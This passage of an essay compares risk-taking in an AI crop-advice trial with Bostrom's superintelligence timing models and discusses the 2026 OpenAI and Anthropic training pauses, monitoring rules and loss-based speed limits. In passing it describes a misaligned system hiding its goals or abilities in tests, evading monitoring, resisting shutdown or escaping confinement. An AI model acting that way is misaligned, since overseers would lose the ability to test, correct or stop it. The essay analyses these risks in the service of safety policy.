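An individual farmer can rarely prove whether the weather or the system's advice destroyed a crop. The comparison villages can solve this problem because they have the same weather but don't receive the advice. If farms using the system harvest 10 points less on average, the ministry could pay every participating farmer for that shortfall, which in the example is about $60 a hectare, or $12 million a region.

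The threshold for compensating farmers can be lower than the 7-point threshold for stopping the rollout, because an unnecessary payment costs only money. If the ministry used the same surveys and paid whenever the measured loss exceeded 3 points, farmers would receive compensation 97.5% of the time when the system caused a true loss of 10 points, and 20% of the time when it had no effect.

The supplier could pay the first part of any loss, up to a cap, and the government or donors could pay the rest. The cap should not apply if the supplier hid a fault.

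### Terms for an emergency approval

The table sets out what an approval for the illustrative three-region trial could contain.

| Term | What the approval could require |
|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | One official outside the agriculture ministry signs the approval and can revoke it |
| Published evidence | The ministry publishes the hindcasts, the known gaps in testing and the reasons for approval before farmers receive any advice |
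| An expiry date | The approval ends 60 days after the harvest unless the official signs a new one |
| Compensation | Farmers receive automatic payments if yields fall more than 3 points below those in the comparison villages |
| A duty to collect data | Paid survey teams measure yields in villages with and without the system, and there is no renewal without their results |

The decision-maker should be independent because a ministry that has promised farmers a new system will find it hard to reject that system. A government could give the job to its food safety regulator or chief scientist, as long as the minister can't dismiss that person for refusing approval.

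The expiry date would make this approval stricter than an EUA, which can last for years if the emergency does. It would also require whoever wants to continue to justify doing so, so that officials can't keep a disappointing system going by doing nothing. The date should fall after the harvest, because farmers who have sown on the system's advice may still need its help to bring in the crop. If the system turns out to be dangerous before then, the official should revoke the approval at once, issue the existing weather forecast and send out local advisers instead.

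Data collection needs its own budget. The FDA's seemingly strict reporting rule for hydroxychloroquine relied on busy doctors to fill in forms, and few of them did. Farmers at harvest time are just as busy, so the ministry should hire survey teams before it signs the approval.

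## Does the reasoning carry over to superintelligence?

An approval like this depends on people outside the trial being able to send food, compare results and stop the trial if the system fails. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, might leave nobody able to do this. The benefits used to argue for urgency are also largest for superintelligence, because it might cure most of the diseases that kill people.

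The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), starting from the roughly 170,000 people who die every day. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for someone with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. The patient may die during the operation, but will die fairly soon without it. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon could help, but the patient may die first.

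In the paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He says he is leaving people who might be born later for future work.

### Where the 97% comes from

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, people alive now have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

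(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The break-even formula from the ten-region example gives the same answer. A successful launch gains each person 1,360 years and a failed one loses 40, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 40/1,360), or 97%. In the food example, an uncovered failure killed 20 times as many people as a success saved, so the threshold was 4.8%. The thresholds differ only because the assumed gains and losses differ.

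The threshold therefore depends heavily on how much those extra centuries are worth. The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to several assumptions.

| Assumption | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years, with every year counting equally | 97% |
| Life expectancy of only 60 years | 33% |
| 1,400 years, with each extra year worth a little less | 93% |
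| 1,400 years, with future years discounted at 3% | 44% |
| The same discounting, and life after the launch is twice as good | 72% |
| Discounting, better life and extra years worth less | 61% |

A shorter life expectancy lowers the threshold most, but discounting also lowers it a lot. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18 discounted years and one of 1,400 years only 33, so success is worth less than twice as much as doing nothing.

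The third row reflects most people's preference for adding ten years to a short life over adding them to a very long one. Bostrom uses a typical figure from health economics, in which the value of a lifespan rises with its length to the power of 0.74. That still seems to allow too much risk for stakes like these. It implies that someone with 40 years left should accept a coin toss between dying today and living another 103 years, which most people would surely refuse.

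### How long to wait

A launch can be delayed while safety research lowers the risk, as it may, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. About 2.5% of people die of other causes during that year, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so their deaths offset only about 1.25 points of that gain.

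As the risk falls, another year of research removes less of it, while more of the people who die waiting would have survived the launch. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *ρ* is the discount rate and *r* is the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

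| Risk removed each year | Best wait without discounting | Risk at launch | Best wait with 3% discounting | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 15 years | 23% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 11 years | 15% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% | 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | 2 years | 1% | 2 years | 1% |

Without discounting, both very slow and very fast research progress favour an early launch, because waiting achieves almost nothing in the first case and a short wait is enough in the second. Discounting usually lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries a launch might bring. But if life after the launch would be far better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

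Even the longer waits leave a high risk. With 5% progress and no discounting, the optimal launch in the model still has almost a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

### Why he would pause late

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly what people can), researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will still apply. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore assumes very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, slower progress for several years and then very little.

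Under these assumptions, a month of delay improves safety more just after AGI arrives than it does earlier or much later. Bostrom therefore often favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, speeding up development is even worthwhile because it brings forward the period when delay improves safety most.

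He also models a pause with safety tests. At the start, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. The developers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing the test equals the risk at that moment. By the first test, the average risk is down to 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24% and a fail raises it to about 64%, so the developers should decide when to launch as the results come in instead of fixing a date. A ministry, which can measure crop yields, should plan a staged rollout the same way. The method is harder to apply to superintelligence because nobody has a test whose failure rate matches the chance of human extinction.

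Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, making progress dangerously abrupt once the pause ends. He finds a pause more attractive when the leading developer gives up part of its own lead, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But that lead may be only a few months.

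The conclusion about late pauses depends on when the greatest danger comes. If it comes during training or internal testing, before anyone has decided to deploy the system, a pause after AGI arrives would be too late.

### One percentage point or ten million years

In 2003, Bostrom reached almost the opposite conclusion. He argued that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed, because extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay would prevent only a small share of them. He concluded this even though he estimated that, if people could eventually settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion potential human lives.

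Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future has at least a billion good years in it, a delay of ten million years loses at most 1% of them. One extra percentage point of extinction risk also loses 1% on average. Reducing the risk by one point therefore justifies a delay of about ten million years, or more if the future is longer.

The two arguments differ on whether it matters that future people get to exist. If it does, extinction destroys almost everything of value. If it doesn't, extinction takes about 40 years of life from each person now alive, and a long delay takes away their chance of 1,400 years.

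With a starting risk of 50% and 5% progress a year, waiting 45 years instead of nine would cut the risk at launch from 32% to 5%. About two-thirds of the people alive today would die during the 45 years, and average life expectancy for the present population would fall from 774 years to 459. Someone who cares only about existing people should therefore reject the longer wait, but on the 2003 argument the reduction in risk far outweighs the delay.

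Bostrom's two papers are consistent. In 2003 he already noted that someone who cared only about existing people would have to emphasize speed more. When readers challenged the new paper, he said he saw the person-affecting view as part of a more plausible mixture of views and would not endorse it as the whole of ethics.

Adding some concern for future people to self-interest can change the answer a lot. In the same example, if people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of everyone who might live later, they could wait 22 years instead of nine, which would halve the risk at launch to 16%. The case for hurrying is therefore fragile even for people who care mostly about themselves and their families.

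A food ministry hardly needs to settle this question. A failed harvest might kill 140,000 people in the ten-region example, but it would not end humanity, so people with very different views about future generations can agree on what to do.

### Killing 97% to extend the lives of the rest

Bostrom writes in a footnote to his paper that the risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. One reader took this literally and imagined a government that could kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. Under the simple model, the plan would therefore be an improvement, although nearly everyone would find it monstrous.

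The reader argued that the original gamble is even worse. If 3% of people survive for certain, they can rebuild and have descendants, whereas Bostrom's version has a 97% chance that nobody survives.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He says that even his later models, which add other considerations, don't support any particular policy. That is a fair reading of the paper, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the later models can also favour launching at a high risk, and a 32% chance of killing everyone corresponds to killing 32% of people for certain.

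He also suggested that actively killing people may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same. Many people would agree, for the same reasons that it is wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient to save five. This defence works better for a government that decides against a ban than for a company that launches the system, because the company is doing much more than allowing progress.

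His last reply was that choosing the survivors by lottery would give everyone the same chance but leave a terribly unequal result. It would, but if equality of results were decisive, it would be better for everyone to die than for 3% to survive, which is very hard to believe.

### Other objections

Häggström (2026), a mathematician who has long written about AI risk, accuses Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!* of using his paper's narrow scope as a "deniability clause". Bostrom can tell anyone who objects to the conclusion that it only shows what follows from one moral view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leaving the one about future generations for later.

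Bostrom can reasonably reply that philosophers often work out what a single view implies, and that governments also pay little attention to people who don't exist yet. But readers remember an image like risky surgery much better than a list of assumptions. Although Bostrom restates the person-affecting perspective in the paper's conclusion, just before he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy", people who quote the analogy may leave that perspective out.

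Häggström also objects that the model measures people's welfare and mostly ignores what they want. Many people care about future generations, and most would probably refuse to take even a small risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for those alive today. He argues that wanting more time for one's grandchildren roughly cancels out wanting a cure in time for one's grandparents.

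The paper does not discuss consent, which may be its most serious omission. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's people to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. The same principle would require a vote in parliament before a ministry risks more regions than its reserves can cover. The surgery comparison supports him, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission.

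Other readers complained that the paper doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. Such an estimate matters because the harm from waiting should be measured against the best alternative, as with a farm forecast. Bostrom accepts that better medicine would justify a longer wait. He writes that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might be best to wait 50 years, since fewer people would die in that time than now die in ten.

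The figure of 170,000 deaths a day has the same weakness as the early estimates of deaths from delaying Golden Rice, which counted years when the crop wasn't ready. A day's delay causes that many deaths only if superintelligence would otherwise have started preventing every death a day sooner. Bostrom himself notes that new treatments from nearly human-level AI would need clinical trials and time to reach most of the world. Treatments that a superintelligence invented would probably need some of that time too.

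### What the food case has that superintelligence lacks

The reasoning about food relies on four things that may be missing if a superintelligence fails.

| | AI in a food system | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Outside buffers | Grain and aid from places that don't use the system | None, if a failure kills everyone |
| Comparison groups | Villages that go without the system | None, once the system affects the whole world |
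| Reversibility | Easy for text messages, harder for automated canals | Doubtful, if the system can resist being switched off |
| Repeated trials | One main season a year | Weaker models, but no second attempt after extinction |

The lack of buffers matters most. At a 10% risk of failure, the three-region trial was worthwhile only while the country's reserves were full. Extinction would be like a failure in every region of every country at once, with no reserves anywhere. A developer might limit a superintelligence to one company or laboratory, but that helps only if the system can't escape.

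The lack of comparison groups and repeated trials also weakens the surgery analogy. A heart patient can ask how many earlier patients survived the operation, and surgeons can learn from those who did not. With superintelligence, humanity is the only patient, and no surgeon has done the operation before. To show with 95% confidence that a launch has less than a 1% chance of killing everyone, developers would need about 300 independent launches without a disaster. Bostrom's 50% starting risk is therefore an assumption to explore, since it has no comparable record to the 39 seasons of monsoon forecasts.

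Earlier AI models do provide some evidence, and Bostrom points out that there may be a gradual series of improvements and releases rather than a single launch. If so, developers could deploy each model in steps and learn from small failures, much as a ministry would. But a more capable model may behave differently from earlier ones. AI testing may also have a problem that maize trials don't. Häggström writes that a misaligned system, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, might understand its situation and hide those goals or its real abilities.

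The reasoning from food shocks therefore applies well to AI that developers can confine and withdraw. It is much weaker for a system that could escape control, where the lack of buffers favours more caution than a ministry needs.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused some of its work at least twice in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the first pause to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

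For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it isolated its research systems more strictly and monitored more of its training. It restarted individual jobs as they met the new standards, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. A ministry could restart a faulty farm system in the same way, beginning with the uses that can do the least harm.

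Many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold when OpenAI published this account on 18 August. Staff were moving them to more secure systems, starting with work on safety and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI also required monitoring whenever the model used tools, including outside training and tests. It says meeting the new security standards has brought great cost and delays to its research. It also wants more evidence of alignment before it goes ahead with the largest run. But passing a test becomes weaker evidence if a developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes, so developers should keep some tests in reserve.

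OpenAI also adopted something close to a stopping rule. It aims for its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff therefore have to justify continuing, which seems right when a failure could be severe. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

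But the monitoring depends partly on reading the models' written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is trying to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make deliberate concealment less likely.

The second pause, in September, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), an article in The Rupture Brief.

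Anthropic, a rival company, has also slowed down. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

All these delays are much shorter than the months or years that are often optimal in Bostrom's models. They show that a company can survive stopping for a few weeks, but they are weak evidence that it could survive stopping for a year while its rivals carried on.

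### How to measure a speed limit

A longer slowdown would probably need an agreement between companies, including on what to measure. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki's proposal for shared limits on 22 November used a measure called perplexity. A week later, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

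Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

The Rupture Brief reports that the loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when they began solving open mathematical problems. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not go below an agreed loss until their ability to monitor AI had reached a set milestone. This resembles the adaptive speed limit for a new technology, except that the companies would set it for themselves.

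Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers the measure a good candidate and quotes a commenter from the AI evaluator METR who prefers it to counting computing power. Companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a limit on computing power alone would gradually allow more capable models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but points out that the loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the scores of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal capability index.

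| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would apply equally to GPT-4o and o1, although o1 is far more capable. It would also stop GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is stronger.

Kaplan also worries, according to 凤凰网, that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. And if a limit covered only pretraining, he expects companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

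Adding more measures helps, but they may give different results. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its index of capabilities accelerated by 90% in April 2024. On METR's measure, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, progress accelerated by 40% in October. Companies that agreed to halve the speed of progress would first have to decide which measure to use.

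*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* explains why this is hard to fix. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better, because one more point could be a tiny improvement or a huge one. A food ministry can at least count tonnes of grain, and a loss of ten tonnes is always twice a loss of five.

The companies can't yet compare their results directly either. Each calculates its loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 may mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. They could fix this by letting an outside body test every model on the same secret text, much as a ministry should hire its own survey teams instead of relying on a supplier's figures. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies.
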